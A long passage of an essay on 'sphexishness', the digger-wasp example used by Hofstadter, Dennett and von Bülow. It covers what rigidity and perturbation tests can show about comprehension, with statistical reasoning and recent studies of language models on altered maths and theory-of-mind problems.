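Hofstadter's column first appeared in September 1982 as "Can Inspiration Be Mechanized?", and he reprinted it in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) as "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity". The seeming paradox is that machines follow rules while creative people seem to break them, so a creative machine sounds like a contradiction. Hofstadter thought there was no real contradiction, and he used the wasp to illustrate what people mean by "mechanical".

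After quoting Wooldridge, Hofstadter joked that the experimenter may have been the one in the rut. Fabre had moved the same wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre knew he was repeating himself, had a reason to, and stopped when he lost patience. Repeated behaviour is therefore sphexish only if the creature fails to notice the repetition.

Von Bülow's *Sphexishness and Capability* (2004) collects Hofstadter's phrases for the opposite quality, antisphexishness, including "a general sensitivity to patterns", "an ability to see sameness" and an ability to break out of loops of every kind. Hofstadter proposed that consciousness is simply antisphexishness "to the highest possible degree", so he must have thought of antisphexishness as a scale. A record stuck in its groove would be at the bottom. A man who realises he is telling his guests the same story as last time would be a good way up, and one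 who realises he always makes the same apology for repeating himself would be higher still.

These phrases cover two abilities, noticing a repetition and ending it, and it is possible to have one without the other. A wasp that takes her cricket in after the fifth displacement has ended the repetition, but she may not have noticed it, since her urge to go below could just have weakened. A woman with a compulsion to wash her hands knows she has just washed them, yet washes them again. The wasp is therefore less sphexish than the woman if the test is ending the repetition, but more sphexish if the test is noticing it.

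The woman is also a problem for the proposal about consciousness, because she is painfully conscious of a loop she can't leave. A watchdog timer is the opposite case. This circuit restarts a computer when its program hangs, so it reliably ends loops, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Hofstadter could fairly answer that the timer deals with only one kind of loop and that he asked for a general ability. But that answer doesn't help with the woman, whose failure to stop doesn't seem to make her any less conscious.

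Von Bülow also objected that people breathe all day and go to bed every night, and nothing is wrong with them for doing so. A pattern is worth breaking only when it does harm, as breathing does under water. Hofstadter therefore asks for too much in wanting a mind that can "detect and terminate any and all patterned behavior", unless the mind can also tell which patterns to keep.

The idea of sphexishness would be the same if the wasp were an animal in a fable. But Hofstadter also called the anecdote a revelation about a living creature, which is a claim about insects. The wasps that broke the loop contradict it as a general claim, but nobody knows whether they noticed anything, so we don't know how high a wasp belongs on his scale.

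### A watcher for the watcher

If escaping a rut requires a mechanism that detects ruts, that mechanism needs monitoring too. Suppose a mechanical wasp goes down into her burrow every time someone moves her cricket. Her engineer adds a counter that makes her take the cricket in after the fifth visit. She no longer loops forever, but an experimenter who discovers the counter can make her go down five times with every cricket for the rest of the summer. The engineer can add a second device to monitor the counter from day to day, but that device will have its own fixed patterns, and detecting those would take a third.

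The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a similar regress in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. In a passage Rickles quotes in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, Lucas wrote that a conscious being can consider its own performance without being something other than the performer. He thought a machine could do this only if someone added a part, which would make it a different machine. He drew on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A mathematician can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system leaves another true statement unproved.

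Hofstadter accepted the regress but denied that it separates people from machines. He called an escape from a rut "jootsing", for "jumping out of the system", and compared it to diagonalization, the technique behind Gödel's proof. Given a list of endless strings of noughts and ones, one can construct a new string whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first string, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second string, and so on. The new string differs from every string on the list. If it is added to the list, the same method produces another missing string. If catching ruts is like this, every system misses at least one pattern. In the passage that Rickles quotes, Hofstadter said that nobody could formalise the whole process "either in a computer or in any finite brain or set of brains". He looked forward to a day when computers would make such leaps too.

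This is a good reply to Lucas. His argument requires people to be free of the limit that binds machines, and the fact that people sometimes break out of a routine doesn't show that they could break out of every one. But the reply doesn't solve the engineer's problem of how a finite machine could watch itself at all without a tower of devices.

Hofstadter's earlier book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) describes a robot that makes decisions, in a passage partly quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*. The robot has internal symbols for things in its world, including itself, and all of them influence its choices. When somebody suggests that it turn left, the suggestion enters the interaction of these symbols and passes up and down between levels. The symbol for the self is part of the process it tracks, and it cannot track everything that goes on inside the robot.

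The mechanical wasp could work in the same way. The engineer could give it a single log of everything it does and a single device that searches the log for repetitions, instead of stacking one device on another. The log would also record each time the device intervenes. After a week the log contains "five visits, then in" many times over, and the device can find this pattern by the same search that found the repeated visits. It doesn't need another device to monitor it, because the log it searches includes its own past actions.

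The regress of watchers then stops, but the wasp still won't catch everything. Her log has a limited length and records only what the engineer thought of recording. If it leaves out the direction in which the cricket moved, she can never learn that she wastes the most time when it moves north. This limitation hardly matters for getting out of most ruts, and in the cricket test she would only need to remember that she had just been below. But it does matter for a definition of consciousness that refers to the highest possible degree. If that means catching every pattern, no finite creature is conscious. Otherwise, Hofstadter needs to say how much less is enough, which a scale alone doesn't do.

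Rickles thinks the limit is more fundamental. To consider itself, a mind has to separate the self it is considering from its own viewpoint, so some part always escapes, and he holds that this would be true even of God. Hofstadter can accept this, because a part that escapes now may be open to inspection a moment later, as the interventions in the wasp's log are. Rickles also objects that a machine programmed to rewrite its rules still obeys a deeper set of rules. But a brain that rewrites its habits still obeys the laws of chemistry, so the objection counts against machines only if a mind is more than its brain. Rickles does believe something like this, since he takes mind and matter to be two aspects of a reality that is neither.

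Hofstadter and his student James Marshall tried to build a self-watching program. They started from Copycat, which Hofstadter had developed with Melanie Mitchell, according to Marshall's *Metacat Home Page*. Copycat makes analogies between strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, it has to work out how *xyz* should change. The obvious move is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after *z*. Copycat could hit this obstacle repeatedly without detecting the repetition, much like the wasp in the Sphex story.

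Marshall and Hofstadter (1996), in *Beyond Copycat*, set out plans for a successor to Copycat that would watch itself, and Marshall (2002), in *Metacat*, described the result. Metacat monitors its own processing, so it can recognise, remember and recall patterns in its "train of thought". It is a finite program with no tower of watchers inside it, which is decent evidence that self-watching doesn't need one. It is weak evidence about the general ability Hofstadter wanted, because Metacat works only with letter strings and watches for the kinds of pattern Marshall equipped it to find. It can notice that it is stuck on *xyz*, but it has no means of noticing that it is limited to letter strings.

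### People who repeat their mistakes

Hofstadter was vague about when repetition is a failing. Christopher von Bülow, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, tried to define this precisely in *Sphexishness and Capability*, dated 12 May 2004. He was mainly interested in people, such as a man who is always late or a woman who keeps taking on more work than she can finish.

Von Bülow began with an ambiguity about capability. Otto is in love with Anna and wants to phone her to say so, but he repeatedly can't bring himself to do it. The call is easy in the sense that he knows how to dial and speak, but in another sense he can't make it. Von Bülow therefore distinguished two kinds of capability. A creature is practically capable of an action in a type of situation if it would perform the action in at least some of a representative set of such situations. The action is practically easy for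 the creature if it would perform it in most or all of them. Someone who sinks one basketball shot in a hundred is practically capable of sinking a shot but doesn't find it practically easy.

Technical capability depends on what the creature would do if it represented its situation differently. If Otto had been certain that Anna was waiting for his call, he would have picked up the phone, so the call is technically easy for him. Von Bülow added that the creature must be able to represent its situation in the required way in some real circumstances. Without this condition, one could call the wasp capable of nearly anything by supposing, as in his example, that she believed she was a dinner guest at the White House.

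"Representation" here includes cravings, fears and pain as well as beliefs. Von Bülow accepted that by this standard cutting off one's own finger is technically easy, given a good knife. The standard excludes little except what a creature lacks the strength, skill or knowledge to do. This suits his purpose, which was to separate those who can't do better from those held back by their own view of things.

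His conditions for sphexishness build on one another. Here *B* is the usual behaviour, *S* is the situations that trigger it, and *B*+ is the better behaviour.

- The disposition to do *B* in *S* is suboptimal if the creature has it, *B*+ is generally more useful in *S*, and *B*+ is technically easy for the creature.
- It is remediably suboptimal if there is also a way of learning, *L*, that would replace *B* with *B*+, if *L* is worth its costs, and if *L* is technically easy after the creature has done *B* in *S*, perhaps many times.
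- The creature is sphexish if its disposition is remediably suboptimal and it is nevertheless practically incapable of *L*.

The wasp that gave sphexishness its name does not meet von Bülow's formal definition of it. He took Wooldridge's account as true and assumed that the wasp cannot learn to skip the visit, so her disposition cannot be remedied. He called her sphexishness "boring" and kept the formal definition for the "interesting" kind, in which someone who is able to learn fails to do so.

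Von Bülow defined a disposition as something that will cause *B* whenever *S* occurs. A man who is late nine times out of ten has no such disposition, unless one redescribes *S* to exclude the days when he arrives on time. Most of the everyday failings von Bülow lists probably have exceptions too, and the first condition would fit them better if it required only that a creature usually does *B* when *S* occurs.

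Von Bülow suggested that intelligent people can keep failing to learn from a mistake because the beliefs behind it prevent their own correction. Some beliefs keep a person away from the evidence, as when someone with a phobia avoids the thing that would prove harmless. He had given a clearer example in *Human Sphexishness*, a draft of March 2003. A horse has learned to lift its hoof at the sound of a bell because an electric shock through the floor used to follow. After the experimenter turns the current off, the horse still lifts its hoof at every bell, so its hoof is never on the floor when it could find out that the shocks have stopped. Other beliefs distort the evidence that does arrive. If Otto thinks people dislike him for his ugly nose, he will blame every slight on his nose and feel confirmed.

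This is a plausible account of how some habits last, but von Bülow supported it with examples and called it a sketch. The horse's situation also differs from the wasp's, because the horse never meets the evidence, while a wasp in the cricket test meets it every time she enters a clear burrow.

The corrected facts don't change the definitions, but they do affect von Bülow's conclusion about the wasp. He pictured her as an automaton with three states. In the first she inspects the burrow, in the second she pulls the cricket in if it is at the entrance, and in the third she looks for it if it isn't. After finding it and putting it back, she returns to the first state, and she has no way of recording that she has already inspected the burrow. The model fits one of Brockmann's results very well, since the wasps she studied always pulled the prey in when she left it in its usual place. But a wasp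 with only these states would never break the loop, and many wasps do. Those wasps, at least, seem to have some way of switching from *B* to *B*+, though it would count as *L* only if it were a kind of learning and not a lapse or chance.

The wasp may not meet his other conditions either. If going down into the burrow again is useful, the visit isn't suboptimal. The wasp also rarely needs to skip the visit, so the benefits of being able to learn to do so may not outweigh the drawbacks.

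### Mechanism and reasons

Dennett first used the wasp in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), which considers whether a mechanistic explanation of behaviour rules out an intentional one. An intentional explanation appeals to what an agent believes and wants. For example, a man opens an umbrella because he thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry. A mechanistic explanation appeals to the physical causes of the same movements, such as nerve impulses and muscle contractions. If science could fully explain everything people do in mechanistic terms, it might seem that nobody ever acts for a reason, and then it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for anything.

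The wasp illustrates this worry. Before the experimenter moves the cricket, it is natural to say that she goes into the burrow because she wants to make sure it is safe. Afterwards, a trigger and a response seem to explain everything she does, and it seems mistaken to say that she wants anything. Keijzer describes her role in the essay as an example of a mechanistic explanation without an accompanying intentional one.

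Dennett denied that a mechanical explanation of behaviour always rules out an explanation by reasons. An engineer can explain a chess computer's move by its circuits, and its opponent can explain the same move by saying that it wants to protect its queen. The opponent's explanation helps in deciding what to play next, and the engineer's doesn't make it false. In Dennett's view, we stop attributing reasons to the wasp because her behaviour turns out not to respond to them, not because she has a mechanism inside her. A person whose behaviour does respond to reasons can still have them, whatever goes on in the brain.

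Dennett needs a contrast for this argument between behaviour that follows reasons and behaviour that only appears to. A moth circling a lamp or an imaginary insect would have illustrated it. Real digger wasps are an awkward choice because Baerends's wasps adjusted how much food they brought to what they found in the nest. The easiest way to predict their deliveries is to suppose that they want their larvae fed and go in to see what is missing. By Dennett's standard, that is a reason to treat them as intentional systems in at least this task. The evidence therefore undermines his example but not his conclusion about people. If anything, it supports that conclusion, since the wasp that adjusts her deliveries is as much a mechanism as the one that repeats her visit.

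### The fear that we are wasps too

In *Elbow Room* (1984) Dennett returned to the wasp as one of several bogeys that frighten people who think about free will. Others include a hypnotist and a puppeteer who secretly control everything a person does. The wasp raises the fear that humans are sphexish too, but in ways too complicated for other humans to see. A much cleverer observer might be able to make a person repeat a routine over and over, as the wasp does, by changing one detail.

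Dennett admitted a good deal of this. No finite creature can respond to every good reason there is, because noticing and thinking take time and there can always be a case it isn't ready for, so every creature will be rigid in some cases. But he denied that this makes people helpless. The wasp is frightening because she is so simple, and he thought philosophers had a habit of applying lessons from simple cases to complicated ones where those lessons no longer hold. People can examine their own reasons, ask others to criticise them, and arrange things so that they don't repeat their mistakes. Someone who knows that she oversleeps, for example, puts the alarm clock on the other side of the room. This kind of control has causes, just as the wasp's routine does, but Dennett held that it includes everything that makes free will worth wanting.

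This answers one version of the fear better than another. Someone who is afraid of being stupid in a way she can't detect may take comfort in learning that she can detect much of her stupidity and correct some of it. Someone else may be afraid because she did not choose the brain that does the detecting. Telling her that her brain is very elaborate doesn't address that fear, since even a brain with a thousand levels of self-correction came from genes and experiences she did not choose. Dennett would say that she wants something no creature could have and nobody is worse off without. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier causes fix every choice, disagree with their opponents mainly about whether he is right, and experiments on wasps have no bearing on that question.

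Other philosophers soon took up the word. Richard Double published "Fear of Sphexishness" in the journal *Analysis* in 1988, and Keijzer includes it among the works that repeat the wasp story.

The fear doesn't depend on the story being true. An engineer could build a robot that behaved exactly like Wooldridge's wasp, and a person could wonder whether she was a more complex version of it. A real wasp that breaks the loop isn't reassuring either, because she may do so just as mechanically. But people may also take the story to imply that because insects seemed clever until somebody looked closely, we might turn out the same way. That argument does depend on the facts, which count against it, because researchers who studied digger wasps more closely found more flexibility than Fabre saw.

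### The frame problem

Dennett quoted the same passage in "Cognitive Wheels", a 1984 essay on the frame problem in artificial intelligence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969, when they were trying to represent actions in formal logic. A program that reasons this way needs a rule saying that if it moves a box, the box will be somewhere else. It also needs a way to infer that moving the box won't change the colour of the walls. This doesn't follow from the first rule, so in the simplest system the programmer has to write a separate statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 100,000 statements.

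Dennett thought this technical difficulty was one sign of a wider one, which he illustrated with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions in advance. The bomb goes off just after this robot finishes proving that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences that it has found to be irrelevant.

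The third robot fails because it has to consider each consequence in order to dismiss it. People mostly think of what matters without ever considering the rest, and Dennett asked how any system manages that.

One proposal at the time was to give a program ready-made outlines of familiar situations. A script for a restaurant meal, for instance, would include a menu, an order and a bill. Dennett thought insects seemed to work by something like this. Natural selection has fixed in advance what the wasp should attend to, so she needn't work out what follows from a displaced cricket, but she has nothing to fall back on when a situation departs from the outline. People use outlines too, but they make many of their own and can think again when one fails. Dennett complained that nobody had a workable account of how experience guides people in making new ones. He used the term "cognitive wheel" for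 a solution that works for an engineer but is as unlikely to occur in a living mind as a wheel is in a living body.

The frame problem arises from what a reasoning system has to do, so it is real whether or not any wasp repeats herself for ever. But the facts change the description of how the animal gets round it. When an *Ammophila pubescens* female makes a brood check, she looks to see what has changed in the nest and doesn't have to infer it. The repeated visit may be part of the same strategy. A wasp that finds her cricket out of place could in principle work out whether the burrow is likely to be affected, but going down again takes a few seconds and requires no reasoning. On that view, the second visit is a quick way round the frame problem, and it takes up a lot of time only when an experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

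Dennett's last use of the wasp before he corrected himself relied most on the facts, because he used it to support an assumption about real animals. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he discussed models of the evolution of cooperation in which each individual is either a cooperator or a cheat for life and cannot change. In a passage that Keijzer quotes, he wrote that this was "not much of an oversimplification" for insects. The wasp is poor evidence for this, because even one that never broke the loop would show only that she handles displaced prey in a fixed way. Finding out whether insects can switch between cooperating and cheating would take experiments on insects that have the chance to do both.

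## What a rigidity test can and cannot show

The cricket test is a perturbation test, in which the experimenter changes one feature of a familiar task and checks whether the animal adjusts its response. When it doesn't, many writers conclude that the animal never understood the task. Their argument has four premises.

1. The system succeeds at a task in ordinary conditions.
2. A small change makes part of its routine pointless.
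3. The system goes on performing that part.
4. If its success had rested on comprehension, it would have stopped.

A rigidity test is meant to show that a system's success never rested on comprehension. Observers can see whether the system succeeds and whether it continues, but it is harder to establish that the routine has become pointless, as the disputes about the inspection visit show. The conclusion also depends on a premise that writers seldom state, which is that a system that understood its task would stop once the routine became pointless.

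In *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology*, the computer scientist Smith made the argument from rigidity part of the definition of sphexishness. Sphexishness is "apparently rational behavior revealed to be really merely reflexive" because it persists where it is no longer appropriate. Smith distinguished this from irrationality, since an irrational agent does act for reasons, though poor ones, and a sphexish agent only appears to. Smith wrote that the wasp seems prudent on her first visit and stupidly over-cautious after a few more, and that after a few dozen we compare her to a broken record and stop judging her as a reasoner.

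People applied the argument to machines long before anyone applied it to a wasp. Smith found a version in Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where Descartes wrote that a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but would inevitably fail at others. Those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding, since reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation.

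Few writers call AI systems "sphexish" outright. Smith comes close, but claims only that a computer of the kind Wooldridge compared to the wasp would be sphexish if undiscriminating signals could set off long routines. That leaves open whether any particular AI system works this way.

The same inference is easier to find in writing that doesn't use the word "sphexishness". *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) classes the behaviour of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, as repetitive when it uses the same tool with exactly the same instructions for at least three turns in a row. The paper takes this to mean that the agent cannot process feedback or learn from what it has done. But an agent that checks three times in a row whether a download has finished would also meet the definition, and a careful person might do the same.

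### People who understand and still repeat

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known evidence against the last premise in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). He asked people to work out how to measure an amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the first jar once, then enough to fill the third jar twice:

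127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

The same recipe solves the next four problems. The problem after those has jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. Roughly three quarters of the people who had practised the recipe kept using it for problems like this. Almost everyone in the comparison groups, who had not practised it, found a short solution.

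A later problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many practised participants failed to solve it in the time allowed. Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. More of them then found the short method, but many still didn't.

These people knew what the task was for and could do the subtraction. In most of the later problems, they had little reason to look for another recipe because the one they knew kept working. It didn't work on the problem with a target of 25, and some people were still stuck. They still understood the task, but they weren't using that understanding to look for a new method.

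Luchins's results also count against the word "never" in the conclusion. His participants could understand why the recipe worked when they first learned it, and only later began to apply it by rote. Someone who tested them only on the later problems would have been misled by their rigidity about how they had learned the skill.

Repetition can even come from reconsidering too often. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that replans its route after every step and moves back and forth between two squares on the way to its goal. If one square looks slightly easier to enter than it is, and leaving is slightly harder, each new plan can send the robot back. A rule against immediately undoing the last move would prevent this. Someone who only counted the robot's steps couldn't tell it from a machine replaying a stored sequence, although it makes a new decision every time.

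### Two programs that leave the loop

Passing the cricket test doesn't require comprehension either. The mechanical wasp's counting program takes the prey in after the fifth displacement. A program with a random one in five chance of taking the prey straight in each time it brings it back would also need five displacements on average. The chance that it would still be repeating the visit after fifteen is 0.8^15, or about 3.5 per cent, so an experimenter who stopped there would almost always record that it had broken the loop.

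Neither program has any information about the burrow. If a rival slipped in during the fourth visit, both would carry on as if the burrow were empty. An experimenter could tell the programs apart by testing each one many times, because only the counting program always changes at the same point. But that comparison would show how each program leaves the loop, not whether a real wasp that leaves after five visits does so for a better reason.

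By von Bülow's standard, the random program hasn't broken the loop, because it has learned nothing. The counting program at least responds to what has happened, but if its counter resets with each new cricket, it still has the disposition that kept it going down.

Chance may matter in real systems too. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tries to open a puzzle box by moving its joints, and often repeats the same series of moves before breaking out of the loop. The paper examines whether the model loops less when its observations contain errors. If so, a model with a less accurate view of the box could look more flexible than one that sees it correctly.

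Some organisms avoid repetition by simple means. A slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system, leaves slime behind as it moves and avoids ground where it senses that slime. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a memory stored in the environment, and as a real case of the trial and revision that people use to solve problems. Even if that is right, the behaviour is poor evidence of comprehension, because a cell can avoid slime without grasping what exploring is for. A mechanical wasp could stop repeating the visit in the same way, by marking the burrow as it left and skipping any burrow with a fresh mark.

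A system can also withstand a change because it doesn't detect the change. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), which argues for testing AI agents as biologists test animals, describes an experiment by Raffin and colleagues on robot locomotion. Controllers that had learned by trial and error used sensors to adjust their movements, while a much simpler controller moved the joints in a fixed rhythm without sensors. Both kinds had competitive scores on the usual tasks. When the researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working. Coping with a change is therefore not enough to show comprehension.

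In principle, a machine could pass every perturbation test by storing a suitable response to every situation. Dennett had claimed that "any behavior controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic", meaning that it must consist of fixed reactions to stimuli. Smith replied that a finite mechanism can still be very large. A person can meet only a finite number of situations, because she lives for a limited number of nanoseconds in a region of space with a limited number of possible physical states. Smith thought Dennett should have followed Descartes, who said only that it was impossible "for all practical purposes" to give a machine a separate part for each contingency. Descartes's claim is more useful for designing a test, because a machine could easily have a stored response to one change, but preparing for every change becomes less practical as the changes become more varied and unfamiliar.

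### How much forty repeats prove

Fabre's forty displacements sound conclusive, but a short calculation shows how much they leave open. Suppose a wasp has the same chance *p* of breaking the loop at each displacement, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that she repeats the visit *n* times without a break is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

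*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For Fabre's forty trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the wasp's chance of breaking the loop at each displacement is about 7 per cent. For Brockmann's series of fifteen, it is about 18 per cent. A wasp with a 5 per cent chance of breaking the loop at each displacement would still repeat the visit forty times in about 13 per cent of runs. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, Fabre would have had to move the cricket 299 times and see the wasp repeat the visit every time.

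Brockmann's mixed results suggest that a chance of this size is realistic. Excluding the wasps that gave up or did not finish, twelve of the remaining twenty-two went through all fifteen displacements without breaking the loop. If all twenty-two had the same constant chance of breaking it, that chance was about 4 per cent per displacement, and about one such wasp in five would go through forty displacements without doing so. Fabre's wasp belonged to another species, so this figure doesn't estimate her chance, but it shows that an animal capable of breaking the loop can still produce a run of forty.

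If the wasp learns, her chance of breaking the routine is not constant. Suppose she learns slowly, so that the chance starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each displacement, reaching 4 per cent at the fortieth. She would still get through forty displacements without breaking the routine about 44 per cent of the time, but she would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through a hundred. The 7 per cent bound would still apply to her average chance over the forty displacements that Fabre tried, but not to her chance at the forty-first. Tiredness or a habit that gets stronger with use could also make the calculation unreliable, because what the wasp has just done would affect what she does next.

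The bound also applies only to the wasp that Fabre tested. However often he moved her cricket, she provides only one observation for estimating how many wasps would break the loop within forty displacements. A single persistent wasp rules out, at the same level of confidence, only the possibility that more than 95 per cent of wasps would do so. If all thirty-one of Brockmann's wasps had persisted through the fifteen displacements in her series, the same calculation would have put the share of wasps that break the loop within fifteen displacements below about 9 per cent.

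### From a count to a conclusion about comprehension

These figures concern what the wasp does. How much they reveal about comprehension depends on a comparison between two probabilities, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

chance of persisting without comprehension ÷ chance of persisting with comprehension.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result has no bearing on the question. A wasp's persistence is strong evidence against comprehension only if a wasp that understood the visit would very probably have stopped.

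Persistence can be weak evidence that a system lacks comprehension. About three quarters of Luchins's practised participants persisted, although they understood the task. Even if every system without comprehension would persist in such a test, persistence would be only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, times as likely without comprehension as with it. Someone who began with even odds would end up 57 per cent confident that a persistent system lacked comprehension. If only 2 per cent of systems with comprehension would persist, the ratio could be as high as 50, and the same person could end up 98 per cent confident. People doing arithmetic are a doubtful guide to the figure for wasps, but those who tell the Sphex story don't give another one.

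More repetitions don't necessarily raise the ratio. If a wasp goes down again to turn round or to check for a rival, she has the same reason to do so each time somebody moves the cricket. Her fortieth visit is then about as likely as her second, whether or not she understands what she is doing, so multiplying forty small ratios together would count one fact forty times. Extra repetitions add the most evidence when a creature that understood what it was doing would have more and more reason to stop.

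The same comparison applies to a wasp that breaks the loop. The random program would almost always break it within fifteen displacements. If a wasp with comprehension would too, the result is about equally likely under both explanations and doesn't favour either.

Some biologists would start with odds against comprehension. As Cherep and colleagues recount, Lloyd Morgan argued against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one could explain its behaviour. That is a reasonable way to set the starting odds when both explanations fit. But it shouldn't affect the likelihood ratio, or a test that could not have detected comprehension would seem to show that there was none. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar warning from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who wrote that differences in results between animal studies are often differences in method.

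### What a better test needs

A better test would make persistence unlikely in a system with comprehension and flexibility unlikely in a system without it. Letting a rival enter some burrows while the wasp watches would meet the second requirement. If the experimenter moved the prey three times in every trial, the random program would take it straight in by the third return in about 49 per cent of trials, with or without a rival, and the counting program would never do so. A wasp that understood the purpose of the visit would usually skip it when the burrow was still clear and go down when a rival had entered. The difference between the two conditions is what matters, because a system can skip the visit often or rarely in both for reasons unrelated to the visit's purpose.

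An inherited rule about rivals could produce the same difference, so the experimenter also needs several unfamiliar threats that call for different responses. Otherwise the test may reveal only one rule that happens to fit. Even changes that seem equivalent can give different results. Cherep and colleagues cite work by Voelcker and colleagues on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task for programs that learn. The programs ranked differently on the two versions, and the same program could behave quite differently in each.

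Each kind of change needs to be tested on many wasps, because repeated trials on one reveal little about the others. Retesting the same wasps on other days would show whether one that breaks the loop has learned something lasting or just happened to leave it early. The experimenter should also choose the number of displacements in advance, because stopping when a wasp succeeds or when the experimenter loses patience makes it harder to compare wasps.

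Repetition also has to put the system at a disadvantage that matters to it. A wasp that wastes a few seconds, or a student who does two unnecessary subtractions, may lose less by carrying on than by looking for an alternative. The experimenter could increase the disadvantage in steps, for example by moving the prey further away each time, and record whether the wasp becomes less persistent. But a longer haul also leaves the burrow open for longer, which might give the wasp a better reason to check it. To separate the two effects, the experimenter would have to give some wasps a long haul with the burrow covered while they were away, and others the same haul with it open.

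A rigidity test should control for each possible use of the repeated visit. The visit may let the wasp turn round, so the experimenter should test wasps that can already reach the prey from where they stand. It may also prevent jams, so the prey should be small enough to go in easily from any direction. If a wasp still goes down under these conditions, these uses are less likely to explain why, and her persistence is better evidence of rigidity.

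Finally, the experimenter has to check that the system could perceive what had changed. Smith wrote that the wasp can presumably see that no enemy has entered while she was fetching her cricket. This needs testing, because she may be facing away from the burrow or attending only to the cricket. The experimenter could move a model of a rival towards the burrow while a wasp hauls her prey back, and see whether she drops the prey or turns to attack. If she never reacts to a rival at that distance, her next visit may be her only way to find out whether one is inside.

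## Controlled tests of AI models on altered tasks

Researchers have been running something close to the cricket test on language models since at least 2023. These models are trained to continue text, and their training text includes many well-known puzzles along with their answers. The researchers change a detail of such a puzzle so that the usual answer no longer fits. If the model still gives that answer, they suspect that its success on the original came from habit. Most of them write about memorisation, rigidity or the Einstellung effect, and don't use the word "sphexish". The Einstellung effect is the psychologists' name for what happened when Luchins's participants kept using their practised recipe for the water jars.

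### Transparent bags and changed numbers

The psychologist Tomer Ullman published an early example in 2023, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In the standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a person who reads the label but can't see inside will believe that the bag holds chocolate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that the person would believe the label.

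*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), turned school arithmetic problems into templates with names and numbers that could vary. Models scored lower when only the numbers changed. This change is milder than Ullman's because the old method still gives the right answer with the new numbers.

Later models handle this kind of change better. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 279 hard problems from American school competitions, along with an altered version of each that the same method would solve. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 per cent on the originals and 95 per cent on the altered versions. Most models scored slightly lower on the altered versions, but the drops were far smaller than the 58 to 80 per cent that an earlier study had found in models up to GPT-4.

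### A problem whose old method fails

Huang and colleagues also wrote a third version of each problem, changing as few words as they could while making the original method fail. In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, someone picks three of them at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

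In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters have to be neighbours, and so do the second and third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible selections. The second presenter can be any of the ten, the first can sit on either side of her, and the third has to sit on the other side. That makes 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 successful selections, and the probability is

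20/720 = 1/36.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that all three people had to sit together, but it answered 1/12 because it left out the condition that the person in the middle speaks second. Only a third of the possible speaking orders meet that condition. Huang and colleagues gave the model the problem twenty times. It answered correctly ten times, and three of its ten wrong answers contained this mistake. A single trial could have made the model look either competent or stuck in a habit.

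On the full set of third versions, o1-mini fell to 78 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 65 per cent on the originals to 39 per cent. Habit can't explain all of these drops, because the third versions were also meant to need more advanced mathematics. A student who understood the originals perfectly might also lose marks on the third versions, but Huang and colleagues didn't test any students.

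The researchers read through 20 errors on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They blamed memorised methods for 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude's. With only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 22 to 61 per cent. o1-mini got about 60 of the 279 third versions wrong, so if 40 per cent is right, memorised methods account for at most about 24 of those errors.

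Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the habit. Before the third version of a problem, they showed the model the original with its worked solution, much as Luchins gave people practice problems. This helped the larger models with some problems and misled them on others. Each model corrected 24 to 40 per cent of its earlier errors but made new ones equal to 18 to 40 per cent of that earlier total. Most models gained less than five percentage points overall. The problems were the same with and without the example, so their difficulty can't explain why right answers turned wrong. Chance could explain some of the change, since a model that solves a problem only half the time will often get a different result on a second try.

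### Misprints and wrong answer keys

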